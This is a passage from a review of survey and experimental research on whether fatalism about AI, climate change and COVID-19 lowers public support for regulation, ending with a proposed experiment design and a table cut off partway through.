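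| Holding all of these constant | +0.16 | +0.12 |

In the raw figures, people who doubted governments supported restrictions about as much as people who trusted them, but in the full comparison the doubters were less supportive. A person one standard deviation more doubtful than another scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on support for slowing AI down, or about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. The gap in support for bans was about a fifth of a point.

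Trust in AI companies, more than worry, was hiding the effect of trust in governments. People who doubted governments were only slightly more worried about AI (a correlation of 0.12), so holding worry constant barely changed the result. But people who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies (0.50), and people who trusted AI companies wanted fewer restrictions (−0.41 for slowing AI down). Many respondents were presumably trusting in general. Those with more faith in governments wanted more government action only when compared with people who had similar trust in companies and in AI.

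Including trust in companies probably makes the comparison of equally worried people fairer. One of the questions about companies was whether AI developers put safety before profit, and someone who believes they do is less worried in a way that general statements about harm may not capture.

Perceived risk still mattered much more than trust in government. Its coefficients in the full model were 0.49 for slowing AI down and 0.59 for bans. It would take about three standard deviations more doubt about governments to cancel the effect of one standard deviation more worry on support for a slowdown. Very few people are that doubtful, so most worried people who doubt governments would still want more restrictions than unworried people who trust them.

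The index mixes two beliefs, since people can distrust a government they consider capable. When the researchers used only the trust question, the coefficients fell to 0.08 for both outcomes. The two questions about power, which are the closest to doubt about control, therefore seem to account for much of the association. However, some respondents may have taken "power to regulate" to mean legal authority.

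A habit of agreeing with whatever a pollster proposes would also make belief in government power and support for restrictions rise together. This habit should affect the score for bans most, because all three statements in that score favor a ban, while one of the statements about slowing AI down opposes regulation. But trust in government was more strongly associated with support for slowing AI down than with support for bans, so the habit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wishful thinking could also contribute, if people who badly want a ban persuade themselves that governments could enforce it.

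These results fit a mild version of the resignation view, in which doubt weakens the wish for protection without ending it. The researchers didn't include the product of worry and trust in their models, so the results can't show whether doubt matters more among the most worried people, as it should if threat and efficacy multiply.

### Fear of losing control

The German survey of 1,506 people is less helpful because, although it measured fear that AI will become uncontrollable, Cremaschi and colleagues did not estimate how much that fear matters among equally worried people. They calculated how much of the variation in each answer another answer could account for by itself. Opinion of the European Union's planned rules accounted for 33 percent of the variation in support for legal requirements, voting intention for 13 percent, and having recently seen something about AI in the media for 12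 percent. These shares don't show whether a relationship is positive or negative, so they aren't comparable with the American coefficients.

In the model, fear of losing control affects support for legal requirements only through people's opinion of the EU rules, which may explain why the fear made so little difference. It mostly separates people who called the rules "appropriate" from people who called them "not strict enough," and both groups supported legal requirements almost equally (92 and 93 percent). Support was lower (73 percent) among those who called the rules "too strict," but relatively few people at any level of fear gave that answer.

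Cremaschi and colleagues also built a separate model for people who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, which comes a little closer to comparing equally worried people. These respondents had explained their view in their own words, and the survey team had sorted the explanations by theme. Whether they mentioned losing control, autonomy or freedom to AI explained none of the variation in their support for legal requirements. But someone who mentions losing control may not be fatalistic, because they may be warning about something they think people can still prevent.

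A newer survey also didn't ask about fatalism directly. Before their experiment in seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents whether AI was a risk or an opportunity, how predictable its consequences were, whether it required regulation, and whether their country should cooperate with others even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. The question about predictability is the closest to fatalism, but it isn't a close match. People may find the consequences of AI hard to predict because they think human choices will shape them.

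### Climate fatalism and costly support

Researchers have measured fatalism about climate change directly. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, analyzed two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. They define climate fatalism as the belief that climate change is unstoppable, combined with a feeling of being unable to make a difference. One of the surveys came from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of opinion polls, which has reported on whether people consider climate change "an unstoppable process."

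Mayer and Smith studied how fatalism and perceived risk affected whether people had changed their behavior because of climate change and whether they were willing to pay to address it. They used a general measure of behavior change instead of a list of particular actions, because some actions, such as installing solar panels, may be too expensive or unavailable in poorer countries. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to have changed their behavior and to be willing to pay, while people who thought it unstoppable were less likely to do either.

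Fatalism also changed how strongly perceived risk was related to these outcomes. Mayer and Smith had suggested that fatalism "might thwart action even among the concerned." If worry does less to motivate people who think the danger is unstoppable, then threat and efficacy roughly multiply, as in Rogers's model, and fatalism reduces support most among the most worried people.

Both outcomes, though, measure support that requires some sacrifice, or at least a stated willingness to give it. Neither measures whether people would endorse a law that required no sacrifice from them. Ben, who supported a law on safety testing but rejected a $200 tax to pay for it, would count as a fatalist who had given up if a researcher asked him only about the tax. So the study is good evidence that fatalism reduces what people will sacrifice, but it leaves open whether it also reduces what they endorse.

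### Doubting that people can act and doubting that they will

An American survey from December 2013 did measure endorsement. The 1,310 adults in the analysis rated their support for six climate policies, such as regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. They also said how willing they would be to take 14 political actions, such as signing a petition or writing to officials, if someone they liked and respected asked them. People who were very sure that global warming wasn't happening did not take part.

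The researchers distinguished two kinds of doubt. *Fatalistic doubt* is the belief that nothing can be done, expressed in statements such as "It's already too late to do anything about global warming." *Constructive doubt* is the belief that people could solve the problem but may not, expressed in statements such as "Most people are unwilling to take individual action." The two were almost uncorrelated (0.08) and had opposite associations with support. These are the standardized coefficients from a model that included both kinds of doubt, two kinds of hope and people's sense of whether an individual can make a difference.

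| | Support for climate policies | Willingness to act politically |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalistic doubt | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| Constructive doubt | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Belief that one person can make a difference | +0.07 | +0.13 |

People with more fatalistic doubt were both less supportive of policies and less willing to act, which counts against the idea that fatalism affects only support that takes effort or sacrifice. The results for personal powerlessness fit that idea better. People who thought a single person's actions made no difference were only slightly less supportive of climate policies, while the association with political action was about twice as strong.

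The results for fatalistic doubt are harder to interpret, because the researchers did not hold worry constant. One statement in the scale was "Humans can't affect global warming/climate change because you can't fight Mother Nature." Someone who agrees may think that the climate changes naturally and that there is nothing to fix. Fatalistic doubt was also closely related (0.64) to what they called false hope, the belief that there is no need to worry because nature, technology or a higher power will solve the problem. Many of these fatalists were therefore probably not worried at all, as in the bottom row of the first table, where a raw comparison exaggerates the harm fatalism does.

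Few people who accept that the climate is warming seem to think first that it is too late to reduce the warming. Earlier in 2013, the same researchers asked other Americans to explain in their own words why they doubted that global warming could be reduced. Of the 469 who answered, 25 percent said people didn't care enough or wouldn't change, 18 percent mentioned greed or money, and only 6 percent said it was too late.

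The Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who thought the world's countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change rose from 51 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2026. Democrats are also especially likely to say that the federal government is doing too little. Their pessimism and demand for policy could coexist because people who expect countries to fail for lack of effort, rather than because success is impossible, have a reason to demand more effort.

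### Other arguments against acting on the climate

The belief that it is too late is one of several reasons for doing little about climate change. Rhodes and Kulin (2026), in *Beyond denial*, surveyed 1,580 Americans about 12 arguments for delaying action without denying climate change. One is "doomism," the claim that any action would now be too little and too late. Another is that the necessary changes are impossible in a democracy because society won't support them.

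In their DeSmog article on the results, *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn't Denial* (2026), Rhodes and Kulin single out three beliefs that went with lower support for government action: that other countries should act first, that policy should rely on voluntary measures, and that climate policies are unfair to ordinary people. Only about a third of respondents agreed with the argument about other countries, but it had the strongest association with opposition. Doomism isn't among the three. That doesn't prove it is harmless, but the argument about other countries seems to be a better place to start in explaining opposition to climate policy.

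Most respondents expected technology to play a central part in solving climate change, and they were more likely than other respondents to support climate policies. Rhodes and Kulin suggest that they may see public investment as a way to get the technology sooner. This optimism differs from the false hope in the 2013 survey, which implied that no one needed to act.

Another survey, of 418 people in the UK, measured fear separately from dread, which is closer to fatalism because the researchers understand it as overwhelming fear with a sense of inevitability. Participants reported how strongly they were feeling ten emotions, and the researchers tested all ten together as predictors of support for climate policies. More fear predicted more support and more dread predicted less, as one would expect if worry and fatalism had opposite effects. However, participants were reporting their general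 mood, not their feelings about the climate, so dread about a medical appointment would have counted too. Helplessness, another of the ten emotions, did not predict support in either direction.

### Believing that a policy will work

The largest body of evidence concerns response efficacy, or how well people think a measure would work. Researchers pooled 89 datasets on climate taxes and laws, with 119,465 participants in 33 countries, and examined 15 factors that might explain support. Perceived fairness and effectiveness mattered most. Knowledge about climate change was only weakly related to support, and demographics hardly mattered.

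This helps fill a gap in the research on fear appeals, which has mostly tested things people do for themselves, such as using sunscreen. Beliefs about whether a remedy works also seem to matter when the remedy is a law. A voter who thinks AI inspections would be useless should therefore be less likely to support them, even if all she has to do is answer a poll question.

But people often decide whether they like a policy first and judge its effects accordingly. A driver who hates a fuel tax because it is expensive has a motive to say that it won't reduce emissions. This habit must explain some of the association between believing a policy works and supporting it. Doubting one policy is also different from fatalism. The same driver may be confident that stricter standards for power stations would work, and someone who doubts AI inspections may want a ban because she thinks inspections are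 too weak.

Experiments could establish whether fatalism itself changes people's views on policy. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) registered one, *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, with a representative US sample. It gives participants information related to their expectations about climate change and society in the long term, and is due to end in January 2027.

### How far the climate results apply to AI

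The distinction between "can't" and "won't" probably applies to AI too. When half of Americans say they expect companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, they are predicting what companies will do, not saying that nobody could stop them. In the 2013 climate survey, the "won't" kind of doubt was associated with slightly more support for policy. If a pollster grouped it with the belief that AI is beyond anyone's control, their opposite associations with support could cancel out, and "fatalism" would appear to make no difference.

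The negative association between climate fatalism and policy support is a poorer guide to AI. Part of it comes from people who aren't worried about climate change because they think it is natural. AI has no exact equivalent of this group, since nobody thinks AI develops naturally, although people who welcome superhuman AI as the next stage of evolution come close. AI fatalists are therefore likely to be more worried, on average, than climate fatalists. A comparison that doesn't adjust for worry overstates how much fatalism lowers support for climate policy, but it could understate the effect on support for AI policy.

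Politics may widen the difference, because conservatives in the 2013 surveys were more likely than liberals to say that it was too late or that the climate was in the hands of God or nature, and they also tend to oppose climate regulation for other reasons. The coefficients stayed similar after controlling for ideology, but a single liberal-to-conservative scale can't capture everything about a person's politics. For AI, the 2023 survey found no effect of political orientation on support for slowing development, so politics is less likely to create a false link between fatalism and opposition.

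Climate policies also place a larger burden on the public. A carbon tax raises the price of driving to work, whereas a rule on AI testing mostly costs companies money. By the reasoning about Ana and Ben, fatalism should therefore lower support less for the AI rule than for the carbon tax. Mayer and Smith's results would then be most relevant to AI measures that burden people directly, for instance by raising their taxes or taking away a chatbot they rely on.

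Fatalism could weaken support for AI regulation more than it weakens support for climate policy, because climate change comes in degrees. Someone who thinks it is too late to limit warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius still has reason to prefer 2 degrees to 3. But someone who is certain that superhuman AI will kill everyone has no milder outcome to aim for, and could at most expect a law to delay the disaster.

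## What experiments with AI messages change

A survey can show that people who doubt governments want fewer restrictions on AI, but not whether the doubt came first. To find out, a researcher could randomly assign half the participants to read that nobody can stop AI and the other half to read that governments can. The groups would then have similar politics, education and trust in companies on average, so a clear difference in support for regulation afterward would have to come from the texts.

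Both texts would have to describe the same danger, so that extra fear couldn't hide the effect of fatalism as it can in surveys. The researcher would also have to measure both whether people endorse regulation and whether they will act on that view, for instance by asking if they favor a safety law and then inviting them to sign a petition for it under their own names.

No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether fatalism about AI lowers support for regulating it. The existing studies either told people that some other danger was unstoppable or changed how harmful AI seemed without changing how controllable it seemed, so they offer only indirect evidence.

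### Telling people that a danger is unstoppable

Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, came close to the ideal design, but they studied COVID-19 rather than AI. They recruited US residents online on March 27, 2020, and included 851 in the analysis. Two groups read opinion pieces that opened with the same paragraph about an invisible killer that had already taken 25,000 lives. One author then wrote that the virus was unstoppable and that he would rather let it run its course. The other wrote that social distancing was working in China and South Korea and would buy time for a vaccine. A third group read nothing.

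The fatalistic piece raised fatalism by 0.17 standard deviations compared with reading nothing, and the optimistic piece lowered it by 0.22. The researchers then asked about support for protective measures, mostly whether people planned to keep their distance and stay at home, but also whether they supported lockdowns. The optimistic piece raised this support by 0.21 standard deviations, while the fatalistic piece had no effect (0.00).

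That zero is hard to interpret because the people who read nothing had not seen the paragraph about the killer virus either. That paragraph may have frightened readers into wanting more protection, while the rest of the piece reduced their support by about as much. Comparing the two groups of readers is fairer because both saw the same warning. Support was about 0.2 standard deviations lower among those who read that the virus was unstoppable than among the other readers.

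The experiment was also too small to show that fatalism has no effect on support. Across individuals, fatalism and support had a correlation of −0.78. Even if fatalism caused all of that, a rise of 0.17 standard deviations in fatalism would lower support by 0.17 × 0.78 = 0.13 standard deviations. With about 280 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference in support was about 0.17 standard deviations, so the researchers could easily have missed a drop that small.

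Comparing the two groups of readers doesn't isolate the effect of fatalism either. The fatalistic piece also included a question about whether people were really willing to keep their distance for two years, and unwillingness is a reason to oppose distancing even if it works. A clean test on AI would need a text that presents AI as unstoppable without also including arguments that safety rules are a bad idea.

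People with higher fatalism scores were more depressed but less afraid. This fits Witte's idea that people can give up on protecting themselves and control their fear instead. It could also mean that people who weren't afraid of the virus to begin with saw little point in fighting it.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction*, came closer to changing only one belief. They gave 98 people a text about how intractable climate change is and 83 others neutral information. The first group saw the problem as more intractable and were less inclined to adopt a low-carbon lifestyle, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they saw the risk. A message can apparently make a problem seem more hopeless without much changing how dangerous it seems, although groups this small could hide a moderate difference.

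Xiang and colleagues used "intractable" to mean that individuals can't solve climate change through their own actions, and the outcome they measured was also personal. Someone who decides that giving up meat makes no difference to the climate might therefore support a carbon tax more strongly.

The closest thing to a fatalistic message in AI research is an op-ed about biased software. Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked about 500 US adults with management experience whether a company should use AI for hiring or lending. A third of them first read the op-ed, which argued that nobody can fully remove bias from AI. The researchers called this the "AI fatalism" condition. These managers recommended the software less strongly than managers who read no op-ed, by 0.28 standard deviations, and thought lawsuits were more likely.

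Reading that AI's flaws were permanent did not make the managers view AI more favorably. But they could turn the software down, and in theory people rationalize only what they can't avoid. The essay also may not have made them fatalistic. When Cowgill and colleagues asked managers to imagine that engineers had spent six months on the problem, those who had read the essay were no more pessimistic about the repair than those who had read nothing.

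### Forecasts of job losses

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In October and early November 2024, most participants read one of three statements about AI and automation from a made-up politician, and the rest read none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs. The balanced statement called the future uncertain and mentioned both possibilities.

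The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Among people who had read no statement, 64 percent said yes. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

This doesn't show that hopelessness leaves support intact, because the politician in the pessimistic statement ended by promising policies to protect workers and bring about a fair transition. In Witte's terms, readers got a threat together with a remedy, which everyone in the debate would expect to raise demand for protection. In a fatalistic version, the politician would have said that the jobs were going and no government could save them.

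"Intervene" is also vague, since a government that subsidizes AI is intervening too. When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, support for stronger regulation or breaking up big technology companies rose slightly, and by similar amounts, after all three statements. Support differed clearly between the groups only for some narrower measures, such as a tax on robots, which was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

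Participants could also say whether they would sign one of three real petitions on Change.org. One called for promoting AI, one for protecting workers and one for both. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, although it had the largest effect on demand for intervention. The optimistic statement lowered willingness by 3.0 points and the balanced one by 3.5.

The balanced statement made people want more from politicians but reduced their willingness to act, almost entirely because willingness to sign the petition for promoting AI fell by 3.4 points. Being less eager to promote AI after reading about its risks is consistent with wanting the government to step in. The optimistic statement mainly reduced willingness to sign the petition for protecting workers, by 2.3 points.

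About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign the petition, but only about 3 percent did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The polling company did not allow a link to the petition until the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether any message affected actual signing.

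The effect on opinion was short-lived. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention. That sample was probably large enough to detect the original 6.7-point effect, but it may have been too small to detect one half as large. People who believe AI is unstoppable hear that claim repeatedly, so an experiment with a single reading may understate how fatalism affects them.

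*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) includes an experiment on forecasts of job losses that came without a promise of protection. The researchers first analyzed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. More people thought AI replaces jobs than thought it creates them. Those who thought it replaces jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for politics, demographics and attitudes to technology.

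To test for cause and effect, the researchers recruited 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the US. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, each British participant read about a future in which AI destroys more jobs than it creates, or the reverse. In both countries, people who read about job destruction reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

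Of all the experiments on AI, this one gives the most support to the idea that a gloomy outlook discourages political effort. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a forecast of job losses did not make people less willing to sign a petition. The promise of protection might explain the difference, but the two teams also used different texts and asked about different activities, so the comparison is only suggestive.

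Granulo, Raff and Fuchs changed how many jobs people expected AI to eliminate, but not whether they thought anyone could prevent the losses. They also had no group that read nothing, so it's unclear whether the job-destruction text discouraged people or the job-creation text encouraged them. According to a University of Vienna press release, the study did not examine the psychological mechanism. Granulo's suggestion in the same release, to tell people that the course of AI isn't predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it, is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

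The experiments also did not test whether people who expect job losses want fewer rules. However, in a separate survey reported in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5 percent of respondents thought AI would replace workers' skills, cut jobs and wages, and benefit only companies. People with such views tended to favor taxing and regulating AI. If the findings from both the experiments and the survey are right, someone who expects to lose their job to AI may want a law against it but be less inclined to attend a meeting about such a law.

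### Telling people when AI will arrive

Other researchers changed people's expectations about the timing of AI. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. Some read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions by 2026. Others read the same forecast for 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast.

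Taken together, the three forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment but did not change their views on a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for job retraining. Earlier dates generally had no larger effect than later ones. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that people who read the 2060 forecast were more worried about losing jobs within the next decade than people who read the 2026 one. The researchers suspect the early date seemed less believable. The survey took place in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away.

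This experiment comes close to testing *expected development*, since every forecast assumed that the technology would arrive. The forecasts may have been too weak to affect anyone's politics. A believer in the resignation view could instead argue that they made people more worried but also made action seem pointless, and that the two effects canceled out. Menon and Zhang did not ask whether participants thought the government could prevent job losses, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

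In an older experiment, reading a story about automation did not raise Americans' support for government intervention either (Ladreit 2022, *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*). Ladreit attributes this to people's ideas about fairness and how vulnerable they felt, not to a belief that automation was unstoppable.

### Messages about other harms

Warnings about AI sometimes raise support for strict measures. In two of the experiments in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more supportive of completely stopping AI development and use. They also wanted stricter oversight of AI in elections and were more inclined to put safety before innovation. In one experiment's control group, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats already supported a ban.

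By contrast, a positive message about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI in an experiment with 2,142 Americans (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). Both results suggest that people want more rules when AI seems more harmful, at least when a government could plausibly deal with the harm.

People may react differently to a danger as large as extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and chose the most and the least compelling as a reason to take an action such as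 signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Fatalism could explain the ranking, because people who think extinction is beyond anyone's control have little reason to write to a politician about it. Trippenbach and colleagues offer other explanations, including that people avoid thinking about death and engage more with dangers close to their own lives. The test can't show which is right, because nobody asked respondents whether they thought extinction was preventable.

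The method also forces some message to come last. If all 18 messages made people more likely to act, the weakest would still score badly, so a low score doesn't mean that talking about extinction puts people off. There was no control group without messages, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone signed anything.

Even messages about jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to political action. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the risk to their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The German students who blamed their own willpower for their screen time reasoned similarly. The workers in the focus groups may not be fatalists, since people who retrain presumably believe it will help.

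### Messages that make AI look controllable

The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, has tried to make people feel that humans are in charge of AI. Its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, pointing out that AI isn't conscious, and describing the people involved at every stage. The institute tested such messages in three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023. The methods supplement, which has the same title and year as the report, lists the messages and questions.

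The questions were well suited to studying fatalism. Participants said whether they supported policies such as independent audits of AI companies' data. They also said whether they thought it was realistic to expect the government, corporations or society as a whole to reduce bias in AI, which measures confidence that somebody can solve the problem. If a message had raised both that confidence and support for policy, that would have been useful evidence for the resignation view.

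However, the institute's published graphs cover neither set of answers, so they don't show whether confidence and support moved together. They show only effects on people's understanding of AI. For instance, explanations of human involvement reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4 to 6 percent compared with reading nothing. People can understand that engineers build AI and still believe that nobody can stop its development.

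Two messages in the second experiment are almost an ideal pair for testing what hope adds when the danger stays the same. Both open with nearly the same paragraph, about companies that put profit before the public interest and cause harm without being held to account. One then says that society is failing everyone and must act now, while the other describes a better future that people can create by working together. The institute has presumably already collected the data needed to compare support for policy after each message.

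Its claims about fatalism are based on focus groups and one-on-one interviews. In six focus groups with 36 people in August 2023, participants who read the definition of AI seemed to gain a sense that humans could decide how to use it. In focus groups and interviews, participants who had argued that AI might take over seemed reassured to read that it has no consciousness. The institute held 100 interviews, in two rounds of 50. Neither the focus groups nor the interviews had a comparison group, and people may go along with whatever they have just read when an interviewer is present.

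FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, makes stronger claims. It recommends distinguishing AI from human intelligence, which it says "reduces fatalism and fear," and talking about who holds power over AI, which it says increases support for regulation. The guide gives no data for either claim. The earlier report's evidence that talk of power leads people toward regulation came from the interviews.

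A message that reduces fatalism could also fail to raise support for regulation if it reduces fear too. Suppose a man wants a pause in AI development because he thinks AI could take over the world, but doubts that anyone can enforce one. If he reads that AI isn't conscious and that humans control it, he may decide that a pause is possible but unnecessary.

### Hope and doom in climate messages

After carbon emissions stopped growing in 2014, *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) examined whether such good news motivates people. In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. The optimistic message didn't make people feel more capable of solving the problem, although there was reason to expect it would. Compared with the pessimistic message, it lowered their sense of risk and their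 distress, and motivated them less to reduce climate change.

An optimist about AI could make the same mistake by announcing that companies have started to test their models more carefully, because listeners may conclude that the problem is being solved without regulation. To reduce fatalism without reducing worry, a campaigner would have to say that a law could prevent serious harm and that no such law exists yet.

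Messages of doom also have drawbacks. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports tests of 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most. Support for climate policy rose most among people who wrote a letter for a child close to them to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. But none of the 11 increased the effort people put into a task that paid for planting trees, and about half reduced it.

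Doom messages didn't increase effort in *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* either. When asked to categorize pictures for an environmental cause, people who had read doom-and-gloom arguments were slightly less likely to take part than those who had read neutral information. But the doom messages in both studies described how bad the disaster would be, and readers may have become frightened, hopeless or just tired of the subject.

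Some readers may also suspect that someone is trying to manipulate them. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed social media posts to 521 people, after training some of them to recognize extreme portrayals of climate change. The training made them see doom posts as more manipulative. People who saw the posts that way also had weaker intentions to act. This is only a correlation, but it fits Witte's account of reactance.

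### The results side by side

This table compares the main experiments. In the last column, only the tree-planting and picture tasks required people to do anything. The other entries report what people said they would do.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Effect on endorsement | Effect on costly support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Forecast of job losses, with a promise of protection | 6.7 points more demand for intervention | No significant effect on willingness to sign a petition |
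| | Balanced forecast | 4.0 points more | 3.5 points less willing to sign |
| | Optimistic forecast | 2.6 points less | 3.0 points less willing to sign |
| Granulo, Raff and Fuchs | AI destroys jobs or creates them | No measure | Less willing to engage politically if AI destroys jobs |
| Menon and Zhang | Year in which AI replaces workers | No change | No measure |
| *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* | Information about deceptive uses of AI | More support for halting AI | No measure |
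| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme of the message | No measure | Extinction ranked last as a reason to act |
| FrameWorks Institute | Explanations of AI and visions of its future | No published result | No published result |
| Cowgill and colleagues | Essay on bias that nobody can remove | No measure, but managers recommended AI less | No measure |
| Hayes and Clerk (COVID-19) | Virus is unstoppable or measures work | No separate measure | About 0.2 standard deviations lower if unstoppable |
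| Xiang and colleagues (climate) | Individuals can't solve the problem | No measure | Weaker intention to live low-carbon |
| Hornsey and Fielding (climate) | Good or bad news about emissions | No separate measure | Less motivation after good news |
| *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* | 11 messages and exercises | Largest rise after writing to a child | No increase in tree planting |
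| *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* (environment) | Doom-and-gloom arguments | No measure | Slightly fewer people did the picture task |

The two experiments that made a problem look hopeless and asked people what they would do about it were on COVID-19 and climate change. Both found that people became less willing to act, but neither measured whether they endorsed a law by itself. The experiments on AI that did measure endorsement changed how harmful AI seemed or when it would arrive. There is therefore some experimental evidence that fatalism reduces effort, but whether it reduces endorsement has hardly been tested.

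### Designing a decisive experiment

A researcher could take realistic wording for the fatalistic text from US Senate hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of hearings held in 2023 and 2024, quotes William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA: "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Dally added that people can send AI software anywhere in the world at the press of a button. The opposing text could argue that advanced AI depends on a few companies and a lot of equipment, which governments can inspect. Both texts would open with the same paragraph about the danger, and a third group would read only that paragraph. Comparing the other two groups with the third would show whether a difference in support for regulation came from the fatalistic text lowering it or the opposing text raising it.

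Before asking about policy, the researcher would check that the texts had changed people's beliefs about controlling AI but not how dangerous they thought it was. It would help to ask separately whether governments *could* control AI and whether they *would*, because these two doubts were associated with opposite views of climate policy.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

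people per group = 16 ÷ *d*²

A text changes how fatalistic people are, and their fatalism then changes their support, so *d* is the product of the two effects. In the 2023 survey of Americans, people who were one standard deviation more doubtful about governments scored 0.16 lower on support for slowing AI down. If that relationship is causal, a text that raised fatalism by 0.17, as the COVID-19 piece did, would lower support by only 0.17 × 0.16 = 0.027 standard deviations.

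| Difference in fatalism between the groups | Expected difference in support | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (fatalistic COVID-19 piece against no text) | 0.027 | About 22,000 |
| 0.39 (fatalistic piece against optimistic piece) | 0.062 | About 4,100 |
| 0.80 (a much more persuasive pair of texts) | 0.128 | About 1,000 |

Most of the experiments on AI had fewer than 4,000 participants in total. If one had included a fatalistic message and found no effect on endorsement, that would have been weak evidence that fatalism doesn't matter. A researcher with a limited budget would do better to make the texts more persuasive than to recruit more people. A chatbot conversation might also work, since seven-minute conversations changed both opinions and petition signing in the British experiments.

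Measuring support by what people do raises a similar problem, because so few people act. If 3 percent of one group signed a petition, as in Battiston and colleagues' study, the researcher would need about 3,800 people per group to detect a fall to 2 percent in the other group. Letting participants donate part of a $5 payment to a campaign for AI rules might be more sensitive, since a fatalist could give $1 and someone more hopeful $2.

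The researcher could also vary the danger, so that some people read about moderate harm and others about a catastrophe. This would test whether the effects of threat and efficacy add or multiply, or whether the messages backfire and lower support. The next table gives invented average support scores on a seven-point scale.

| | Moderate harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can control AI | 4.0 | 5.0 |
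| Nobody can control AI, if the effects add | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Nobody can control AI, if they multiply | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Nobody can control AI, if fear backfires | 3.7 | 3.4 |

Whether the effects add or multiply matters only in the catastrophe column, where fatalism lowers support by 0.3 points if they add and by 0.6 if they multiply. The last row is the only one in which a greater danger makes fatalists less supportive, as Witte's model predicts. If people still want rules when they feel resigned, endorsement should barely fall in any of these cases, while donations should fall more. If people come to like what seems inevitable, those who read that nobody can control AI should also like AI more. The researcher could check this by adding one question.

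Legislators may be worth testing as well as the public. According to the analysis of the Senate hearings, Senator Richard Blumenthal knew that various experts had called for a pause, but argued that it wasn't feasible because he thought AI would keep developing anyway. Fatalism might discourage a senator more than a voter answering a survey, because a senator has to spend time and political capital on a bill.

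## Whether the kind of measure matters: safety rules, pauses and treaties

Senator Blumenthal rejected a pause because he thought AI would keep developing anyway, but he still supported regulation. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a license before developing the most advanced AI. If voters reason the same way, fatalism lowers support for a pause much more than support for safety rules, and a pollster who asks only about "regulation" will hardly detect the effect.

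### What each belief implies for each measure

A fatalist has reason to call a measure futile only if she doubts something it needs to work. Testing rules need regulators who can inspect AI companies. Liability laws, which make companies pay for the harm their AI causes, need courts that will award damages. Neither requires companies to stop developing AI, so expecting superhuman AI is no reason to reject them. A national pause works only if companies at home stop and companies abroad don't take their place, and a treaty works only if foreign governments also keep to it.

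The table shows how much each belief should lower support for each measure, compared with the support of someone equally worried who doesn't hold the belief. Doubt about rivals has its own row because a person may trust Congress to police OpenAI but not trust Beijing to police DeepSeek.

| Belief | Testing rules and liability | National pause or ban | Treaty to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
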